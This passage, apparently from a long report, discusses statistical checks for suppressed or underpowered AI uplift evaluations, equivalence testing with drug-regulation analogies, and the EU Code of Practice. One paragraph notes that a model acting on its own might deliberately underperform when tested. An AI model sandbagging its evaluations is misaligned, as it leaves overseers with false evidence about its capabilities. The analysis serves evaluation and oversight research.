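Hartgerink and colleagues applied the method to eight psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. About 10,400 articles reported at least one nonsignificant result, and 66.7% of these showed evidence of at least one false negative. At the team's threshold of 0.10, chance alone would produce 10%. The 66.7% is a share of articles, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the null results were wrong. An article with thirty null results can count even if only one is a false negative. The rate rose from 57.7% for articles with a single null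 result to 84% for those with at least twenty.

Reporting habits could also have raised the rate. The software that collected the p-values could read only results in the standard format, so if authors gave full statistics for near misses and wrote "ns" for everything else, it would have collected too many values close to 0.05. The team suspected something like this in the older articles, which more often called such p-values marginally significant. The share of articles with evidence of a false negative fell from 77% in 1985 to 55% in 2013, but the team could not tell whether reporting had changed or researchers had begun to study smaller effects. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because near misses are the null results it would least want to report.

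Fisher's method is also limited because it can show that a set of null results contains a missed effect, but not which result missed it or how large the effect might be. Hartgerink and colleagues applied the method to 63 nonsignificant replications from a project that had repeated 100 psychology studies. The combined p-value was 0.039, some evidence that at least one real effect had gone undetected. But the data fitted any number of small real effects from none to all 63, or up to 21 medium ones.

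It also needs several tests to work well. The team simulated a small effect, a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. With five null results, it detected a miss 39% of the time when each study had 62 people and 72% of the time when each had 119. With 25 null results from studies of 62 people, it detected a miss 85% of the time. For a medium effect, the simulations gave 89% with only three studies of 33 people, but that looks too high. They also gave an ordinary t test 81% power in a single study of that size, while the standard formula gives under 60% even for a lenient one-sided test at the 0.10 level.

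A positive result from Fisher's method shows that "no significant uplift" is a poor summary of the data, which may matter more to a regulator than the company's motives. It does not show that anyone suppressed anything, because an honest company with a slightly dangerous model and small trials would produce the same pattern. A company can also defeat the method by leaving out near misses along with significant results, as may have happened in the ecology articles.

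### Bunching just above 0.05

Researchers who reverse p-hack only until a result is no longer significant should produce a bump in p-values just above 0.05. Chuard and colleagues looked for this bump in ecology and did not find it. They compared the number of p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 with the number between 0.10 and 0.15. This works for balance tests, where there is no real effect, but it would mislead a reader of capability tests. If a model does help people and each of a company's tests has 50% power, about 12% of p-values from honest testing fall in the lower band and 7.5% in the upper one, so an honest company would appear to be reverse p-hacking.

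It is better to compare narrow bands on either side of 0.05. The p-curve never rises when results are reported honestly, so clearly more p-values between 0.05 and 0.06 than between 0.04 and 0.05 would be suspicious whether or not the model helps. This comparison needs a lot of data, because only about ten of every thousand p-values from tests of a harmless model would fall in each band.

Reverse p-hacking may not leave a bump even in a large sample. Elliott and colleagues distinguish researchers who stop as soon as a result passes the threshold from those who try every version and report the best one. A developer reversing the second strategy would run several analyses and publish the highest p-value. If the model gives no help and the developer runs two independent analyses, only 0.25% of published p-values will be below 0.05, 0.75% will be between 0.05 and 0.10, and 1.25% will be between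 0.10 and 0.15. The curve rises steadily, without a bump. Two analyses of the same data usually give similar p-values, so the real curve would rise less steeply.

Choosing the highest of several p-values would produce a shortage of low values much like the one in the ecology articles, so the absence of a bump there is weak evidence about which practice caused the shortage. In Elliott and colleagues' simulations, isolated bumps appeared only when p-hackers made choices that barely changed the p-value, such as how to calculate the standard error. A reverse p-hacker who drops an outlier or redefines the outcome is more likely to end up with a p-value well above 0.05.

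This is probably the least useful check for a single AI company's reports. It might work on several thousand results from many developers, but only if they all used the same threshold. If some companies apply corrections and others don't, each group's bump would appear in a different place.

### Estimates that lean the same way

Fisher's method ignores the direction of the effects. Suppose five separate trials, each with 30 people per group, all estimate that a model improves scores by 0.3 standard deviations. Each trial has a p-value of about 0.25, so each developer can report no significant uplift. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.17, which is inconclusive. But all five estimates favour the model, and if the model had no effect, this would happen about once in 32 tries. Pooling the trials uses both their sizes and their directions, and gives an estimated gain of 0.3 standard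 deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.53 and a p-value of 0.009.

Counting how often each group did better takes little data. The count is misleading when comparisons share participants, which is why the consistent lead of GPT-4 users in OpenAI's study was weaker evidence than it looked. A flaw common to every trial would also make the results consistently favour one group. For example, graders who can tell which answers came from people with AI might score them higher, and participants given a new tool might try harder.

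Suppressing significant results shrinks the average published estimate of a real effect but does not bring it to zero. In the earlier example, a model improves scores by half a standard deviation and each trial has 40 people per group. If developers publish only the nonsignificant trials, the published estimates will average about 0.28 standard deviations, so readers who pool them will see a little over half of the true effect. Journals that publish only significant results create the opposite and more familiar problem of making effects look too large.

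A developer can remove the lean by omitting every trial that favours its model by a noticeable amount, whether or not the result is significant. The remaining estimates would then be close to zero, and only the number of missing trials could reveal the suppression.

### Comparing a developer's results with outside ones

All the checks so far use a company's own numbers. Comparing those numbers with independent results on the same model removes one alternative explanation for null results, that the model is harmless, because a harmless model should be harmless in both sets of tests. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up made this kind of comparison, with the advantage of internal data.

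Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 100 dangerous tasks, and an independent team gets the same model to solve 25 of 100 similar ones. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation. As with the two RE-Bench scores, one gap is weak evidence of bias, because the teams may have tested the model differently. A consistent gap across many models is stronger evidence. If honest differences in method are equally likely to favour either side, the developer should get the lower score about half the time, and would get it on nine or more of ten models by chance about once in 93 tries.

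That calculation depends on how outsiders choose what to publish. An independent team has little reason to write up a test that agrees with the company's, and a higher score is more newsworthy. If outsiders publish only when they find more than the developer did, every developer will appear to understate its models' abilities. The developer may also decide who gets access and for how long, which can bias the comparison the other way. Developers and outside teams can avoid both problems by agreeing beforehand on the model version, the tasks and the number of attempts, and by committing to publish whatever the result.

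A persistent gap would show that the developer's tests are less sensitive than the outsiders', but not whether the developer intended this. Intent may not matter for a decision about releasing the model. A regulator who knows that a company's scores are usually half those of an independent team can adjust for the difference without accusing anyone.

### What the checks can tell apart

The table shows what each check would be likely to show in three situations. It assumes independent tests and well-run trials.

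| Check | Harmless model, full report | Harmful model, small tests, full report | Harmful model, significant results left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few low p-values | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if there are dozens of tests |
| Too few significant results for the tests' power | False alarm if the outside estimate is too high | No alarm if the estimate is right | Alarm |
| Fisher's method on null results | False alarm 10% of the time | Alarm, if there are several tests | Alarm, unless near misses are also missing |
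| More p-values just above 0.05 than just below | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if there are many hundreds of p-values |
| Estimates leaning the same way | No alarm | Alarm | Weaker alarm |
| Outside results on the same model | No alarm | No alarm, because errors go both ways | Alarm |

Only three checks can distinguish suppression from both innocent explanations: looking for too few low p-values, looking for a jump at 0.05, and comparing the report with outside results. The first two need far more p-values than a single report contains, and the third needs access to the model. The checks that work on five or ten results are better at finding real effects that small tests missed than at detecting suppression. They are still useful, because a developer that honestly missed a harm also should not release its model as though it were safe.

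A clean result from any of these checks is weak evidence of honest reporting. Replication Index's post on bias testing points out that a nonsignificant bias test may mean there is little bias or too few studies to detect it. A clean result on six published p-values doesn't show that a report is unbiased, just as a null result from forty participants doesn't show that a model is safe.

Running many checks produces false alarms. A watchdog that applies six checks to each of 20 honest reports, at the 5% level, should expect about six. It should publish every check it ran, including those that found nothing, and treat an alarm as a reason to ask for more data.

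### What a report has to disclose

Outsiders cannot run most of these checks because current reports omit the numbers they need. For every test, they need the exact p-value before any correction, the significance threshold, and whether the test was one-sided. "Not significant" is enough for a simple count, but not for Fisher's method or the bunching check. OpenAI's footnote on GPT-4, for example, omits an important p-value.

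Readers can calculate power from the number of people or attempts in each group and the spread of their scores, and they can pool results using the estimated effect and its direction. A list of which tests used the same participants or related tasks would prevent the false alarms that come from treating those tests as independent. For comparisons with outside results, the report should give the exact model version, the tools, the number of attempts per task and whether safeguards were on.

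For tests that people either pass or fail, the simplest disclosure is the number of people and successes in each group, which Hong and colleagues gave for their laboratory trial. Anyone can use those four numbers to calculate the p-value, the confidence interval, the direction of the difference and the trial's power to detect any effect they choose. For graded scores, the equivalent is each group's average, standard deviation and size. Researchers can publish all these figures without revealing what the tasks were.

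Developers who know about the checks could try to evade them, but the methods partly compensate for one another's gaps. If a company removes only significant results, Fisher's method can detect the near misses that remain. If it removes every result with a p-value below 0.10, the number of published tests needed to expose the shortage of low p-values drops from 59 to 29, and if it removes everything below 0.20, to 14. The easiest way to evade all the checks is to publish very few exact numbers. Companies can do this without intending to hide anything, and Kaur's review of public reports suggests that it is already normal.

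## Requiring developers to show that a capability is absent

The checks for suppressed findings need more exact numbers than developers publish. A regulator could avoid this problem by assuming a capability is present until the developer shows that any uplift is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. A finding of "no significant uplift" would not count as evidence of safety. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi proposed this approach for a model's success rate on dangerous tasks. Statisticians use the equivalence test for trials that compare groups of people.

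### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference between two groups is at least as large as the margin, in either direction, rather than from the assumption of no difference. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference above the upper margin and one to reject a difference below the lower margin. If both succeed at the 0.05 threshold, the true difference probably lies between the margins. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

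A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how models' safety scores change when they run inside different supporting software. It used a margin of 2 percentage points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. One type of software changed the scores significantly (p = 0.017), but the change was within the margin. A result can also fail both the test for a difference and the test for its absence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow harmful training spreads to a model's general behaviour, fixed its margins before the experiments. In one experiment the interval was too wide to fit within the margin, and the study concluded that it had established neither the effect nor its absence. Under current practice, a developer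 with such a result could report that it found nothing significant.

For dangerous capabilities only the upper margin matters, because nobody needs protection from a model that makes attackers worse. The developer therefore runs one test instead of two, and passes if this upper bound is below the margin:

upper bound = estimated uplift + 1.645 × standard error

A small trial now counts against the developer because its standard error is larger. Suppose a regulator sets a margin of 15 percentage points for the earlier forty-person trial. If two people in each group of twenty had succeeded, the upper bound would be about 16 points and the company would fail, even though the success rates were equal. With 20 successes out of 200 in each group, the bound would be about 5 points. Noisy scoring also widens the interval, so the company has a reason to pay for careful graders.

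But the reversal does not penalise every kind of bad trial. If the task were so hard that nobody in either group of twenty succeeded, the AI group's true success rate could be at most about 14%, so the company would meet the 15-point margin with a test that could hardly detect anything. Weak elicitation has a similar effect, because it lowers the estimate without widening the interval. An equivalence test therefore still needs a positive control.

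### What the laboratory trial can rule out

The 95% interval for uplift in the 153-person laboratory trial ran up to 2.62, so the trial rules out a threefold uplift but not a twofold one. The one-sided test above is slightly more lenient because it allows a 5% error at the upper end instead of 2.5%, but its bound of about 2.2 still does not rule out a doubling.

Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of laboratory procedures. That conclusion is fair if a doubling does not count as substantial, but they had designed the trial to detect a 2.15-fold increase, and the results narrowly failed to rule out an increase of that size.

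The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for a harmless model to pass 95% of the time. The first column of sample sizes uses the internet group's observed success rate, and the second uses the rate the team had expected.

| Uplift to rule out | People per group if 6.6% succeed without AI | People per group if 18.8% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1,860 | 570 |
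| Twofold | 640 | 195 |
| Threefold | 255 | 78 |
| Fivefold | 120 | 36 |

If the success rate had been as expected, the trial would have been almost exactly large enough to rule out a threefold uplift. Using a pilot to choose a slightly easier task can therefore save more money than any statistical refinement.

### Heart attacks and diabetes drugs

Drug regulators have required companies to rule out harm in this way for about twenty years. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) advised companies on how to show that a new drug for type 2 diabetes does not unacceptably raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Before approval, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that the bound was below 1.3.

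Under this rule a company could not pass by observing very few events. With 15 events in each group, the upper bound would be about 2.05 and the drug would fail. With 30 in each group the bound would be about 1.66, and with 120 about 1.29. The FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. It asked companies to include patients at higher risk, to have an independent committee judge events without knowing which drug a patient had taken, and to plan an analysis combining all the relevant trials, which made it harder to leave out an unfavourable one.

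Twelve years later the agency dropped the rule. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the earlier guidance, explains that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events (those caused by blocked blood vessels) and that some had found a reduced risk. The draft instead recommends treating a minimum number of patients with each drug, including 1,500 for at least a year, 500 for at least two years, and 1,200 who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease.

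The new standard is weaker for common harms. If none of 1,500 patients has a particular reaction, the company can rule out a rate above about 1 in 500, but that is little help in detecting a 30% increase in heart attacks, which many diabetic patients have anyway. The 2008 rule arguably made companies pay for large trials to exclude a danger that did not exist, but nobody knew that beforehand, and without the trials doctors might not have learned that some of the drugs protect the heart. The FDA relaxed the rule once it had evidence about many drugs, and AI developers do not yet have a comparable record.

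### The heart-rhythm trial

A second rule requires companies to show that a trial could have detected the harm. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of each heartbeat during which the lower chambers contract and electrically reset. This can lead to a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes, and regulators have withdrawn several drugs because of it. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) recommends a dedicated trial for most new drugs. The result is negative only if the upper bound for the drug's largest average effect at any time after the dose is below 10 milliseconds. This threshold is meant to give reasonable assurance that the true effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds, a level at which drugs do not seem to cause torsade.

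The trial should also include a positive control that lengthens the interval by about 5 milliseconds, close to the smallest effect that worries regulators. Under FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), the control must produce a significant increase, and the size and timing of that increase should resemble the control's usual effect. If the effect is much larger than 5 milliseconds, regulators may doubt that the trial could have detected a small one. These conditions would have settled much of the dispute over diethylstilbestrol in the BPA studies.

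Companies should also test the drug at doses well above normal if this is safe. The October revision allows them to omit the positive control if they have good data at exposures sufficiently above the highest expected in patients, commonly twice as high. If they cannot reach such exposures, strong laboratory evidence of low risk can compensate. Without either the control or the laboratory evidence, regulators are reluctant to conclude that there is no effect. An upper bound below 10 milliseconds then suggests only that the true effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 milliseconds.

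A drug that fails this trial can still reach the market. A positive result leads to closer heart monitoring in later trials, but it does not mean that the drug causes dangerous rhythms. Companies therefore have less to lose by reporting a positive result honestly than they would if it ended the project.

### Proposals for uplift trials

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend similar methods for AI. They want researchers to use 95% power and uncorrected p-values, and to follow up nonsignificant results with equivalence tests against policy-relevant margins set in advance. "No significant difference" would no longer be an acceptable conclusion. Researchers would also test the model alone, to show whether the participants failed to use abilities that the model has.

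Their review of past work shows why they want this. Of the nine public evaluations they list, four give no sample size, and only OpenAI's came with its data. Anthropic estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 made people's plans for acquiring bioweapons 1.7 times as good, and the review lists the result as not significant. That label does not distinguish an upper bound of 1.9 on the ratio from an upper bound of 6, though the two would mean very different things.

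They also recommend preregistration. Publishing a plan for a weapons-related trial could reveal sensitive methods, so they suggest that national AI safety institutes keep confidential registers and have independent experts review each plan before data collection begins. The review matters because registration alone cannot remove bias already in the plan. For an equivalence test, the plan would have to fix the margin, the outcome, the comparison group, the elicitation methods, the positive control and the stopping rule. The institute could later confirm publicly whether the company had followed the plan while keeping the plan itself confidential.

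The weakest part of the proposal is its example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, a fivefold uplift. If 10% of people succeed without AI, a trial with 95% power to detect a fivefold uplift needs only about 35 people per group, compared with 175 for the increase from 10% to 25% in the earlier example. The laboratory trial, which could not rule out a doubling, would easily pass at that threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues offered the figure only as an illustration, but a company could cite it to justify a small trial.

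### The EU code and company frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice is the most detailed official text on how developers should test their most capable models. It is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. Companies that sign the Code promise evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour" (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), which the glossary breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power only as examples of how a company might demonstrate internal validity. The Code sets no minimum power and does not require equivalence tests, so a company could sign it and still rely on a nonsignificant result from a small trial.

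The Code is stricter in other respects. Signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are concerned about. They must give the EU's AI Office all the results relevant to a risk, a justification for calling the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The 2025 audit by Reed and colleagues found no company that had published such conditions. The public may still not see them, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

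The Code also requires a "safety margin", which is different from the margin in an equivalence test. It is the distance a company chooses to leave between its estimate of a risk and the level it would consider unacceptable, to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. This covers sources of error that a confidence interval doesn't include, but if the margin isn't stated as a number, it is hard to show that a company has failed to meet it.

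Company policies are vaguer still. Neither Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" nor OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance", both quoted by Vaccaro and colleagues, contains a number that a trial could exclude. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that thresholds can be abstract and that turning them into tests takes an enormous amount of work on how an attack might unfold. That explains why the first versions of these policies lacked numbers, but regulators have set workable margins without fully understanding a harm. The 10-millisecond limit, for example, applies to a measurement that the guideline itself calls an imperfect indicator of risk.

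### Who sets the margin

A company that sets its own margin can make it wide enough to pass. The FDA avoided this by publishing the same limits for every company. An AI safety institute or regulator could do the same for each kind of harm, though it would have to rely on judgement at first, as EFSA's experts did when they set the 7% limit for bee colonies.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, offers a partial solution. It reports the tightest margin the data support, instead of choosing a margin and reporting whether the data met it. An AI developer could likewise publish the upper bound and let readers compare it with their own margins. A regulator who considers a twofold uplift unacceptable and one who accepts anything below threefold could both use the laboratory trial's result.

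A company that publishes the bound can still choose a favourable scale, so the plan should specify whether the effect will be measured as a difference or a ratio. In the laboratory trial, the upper bound on AI's effect on the success rate was about 6 or 7 percentage points. On those data, a company would pass if it had promised to rule out a 10-point increase but fail if it had promised to rule out a doubling. Ratios are also unreliable when few people succeed without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without the model, as a warning that deserves the highest scrutiny. But if 5% of people can do the task unaided, a comparison group of twenty will contain no successes 36% of the time.

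An equivalence test also does not prevent drift when a company compares each model only with its predecessor. Five successive releases could each increase uplift 1.9-fold, pass a test with a twofold margin, and together increase uplift about 25-fold. The Code limits this drift. It lets a company skip some testing if a new model is as safe as a reference model, but a reference model released since the Code's publication must itself have been through the full assessment. Comparing every model with people who have no AI would prevent drift more reliably, as long as researchers can still find such people.

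### Cost and secrecy

Ruling out a twofold uplift at the laboratory trial's success rate would take about 1,280 people. The original participants had 39 four-hour sessions each, so the larger trial would use up to 200,000 participant hours in laboratories equipped for work with infectious material. By the time it finished, the developer might have released another model. This time and delay are a serious objection to requiring a full trial for every release, although an easier task would reduce the number of participants to about 390.

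Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running large trials occasionally and using a regression fitted to earlier trials to predict other models' uplift from their benchmark scores. A high prediction would trigger a new trial. This would save money, but nine published evaluations with different tasks and methods are far too few to fit the regression well. Its predictions would also be least reliable for models much more capable than any in the data, which is where regulators would most need accurate predictions.

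Information hazards often need not limit sample size, because the dangerous part of a trial is usually the task, and 600 people can do the same harmless substitute as easily as 60. Participants in the laboratory trial, for example, made a relatively harmless virus with techniques that would also work for dangerous ones. The difficulty is knowing how far a result on the substitute applies to the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, and their appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25. A correlation that low explains only about 6% of the variation, so a tight upper bound on the substitute would be weak evidence about the real task.

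### What better elicitation could still find

An upper bound from a trial covers only the model, users, tools and prompts in that trial. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing can therefore establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum. Their best example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded 71% of the time with one attempt and 100% with several.

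A confidence interval would not have revealed the first team's error. If the team had seen five successes in 100 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound would have been about 10%. More attempts would have narrowed the interval around 5%, making the wrong answer look more certain. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the elicitation, the scoring and the kind of attack assumed, as well as on the model.

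Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess the risk of misuse, because they would need to find only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it can do. Testers have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if attackers steal the model or the company publishes it. The argument is weaker for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had elicited or might deliberately underperform when tested.

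Failing to find a capability can be strong evidence of its absence. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, accepts this when the developer shows a large margin of safety. For example, there is little concern that better prompting would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, a weapons expert. The question is how much elicitation might improve and whether a model falls short of the capability by more than that. The guide also predicts that this argument will stop working as models improve, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to show that its safeguards work instead.

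Just as drug companies can test above the normal dose, AI developers could test models with more help than they expect attackers to have, using fine-tuning, specialised tools and many more attempts. The upper bound from those tests would then have to fall below the margin. Drug companies can measure exposure in the blood and aim for twice the expected level, but there is no unit for measuring elicitation, so developers would have to justify each choice. The result would also need an expiry date. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) offers a way to estimate how long a model could be over a threshold before testers notice, and regulators could use such estimates to decide how often to repeat the tests.

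Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that testers who see only a system's inputs and outputs cannot, in general, certify properties that must hold for every possible input. They can certify average performance across known kinds of situations if they test enough. A developer can therefore use such tests to support the claim that novices rarely gain much from its model, but not the claim that no prompt will ever produce dangerous instructions.

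### False alarms and missed dangers

Reversing the burden of proof swaps the meanings of the two error rates. The 5% threshold now limits the chance of clearing a model whose uplift is as large as the margin, and power becomes the chance that a harmless model passes. With 80% power, one harmless model in five would fail the trial.

How strict the threshold should be depends on how bad each mistake would be and how likely the model seemed to be dangerous before testing. Suppose, as Kaur does, that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times worse than delaying a harmless one. Release is then justified only if the probability of danger is below about 1%. If an observer initially puts that probability at 10% and the model passes a test with a 5% threshold and 95% power, the estimate falls to 0.6%, which is low enough. If the observer starts at 50%, it falls only to 5%. The threshold would then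 have to be about 1%, and the trial would have to be nearly 50% larger. A single threshold will therefore be too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

False alarms also accumulate. A harmless model that has to pass ten independent tests, each with 95% power, will fail at least one about 40% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would raise that rate, and a developer claiming that all ten capabilities are absent does not need one. If any capability is present, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it, so the chance of wrongly claiming that all ten are absent is also at most 5%. For the same reason, the drug in the heart-rhythm trial has to pass at every time point without a correction.

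A company whose harmless model fails by bad luck should be able to run the test again. But if it can repeat the test until it passes, a model with an uplift at the margin has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts, compared with 5% on a single attempt. The FDA's approach to diabetes drugs avoids this, because a company that failed could run another large trial and combine it with the earlier ones. In AI testing, a company could likewise add participants under a plan that pools all the data and corrects for the repeated analyses. Meanwhile, it could release the model to vetted users or with stronger safeguards, so that failing the test would be less damaging than having to cancel the product.
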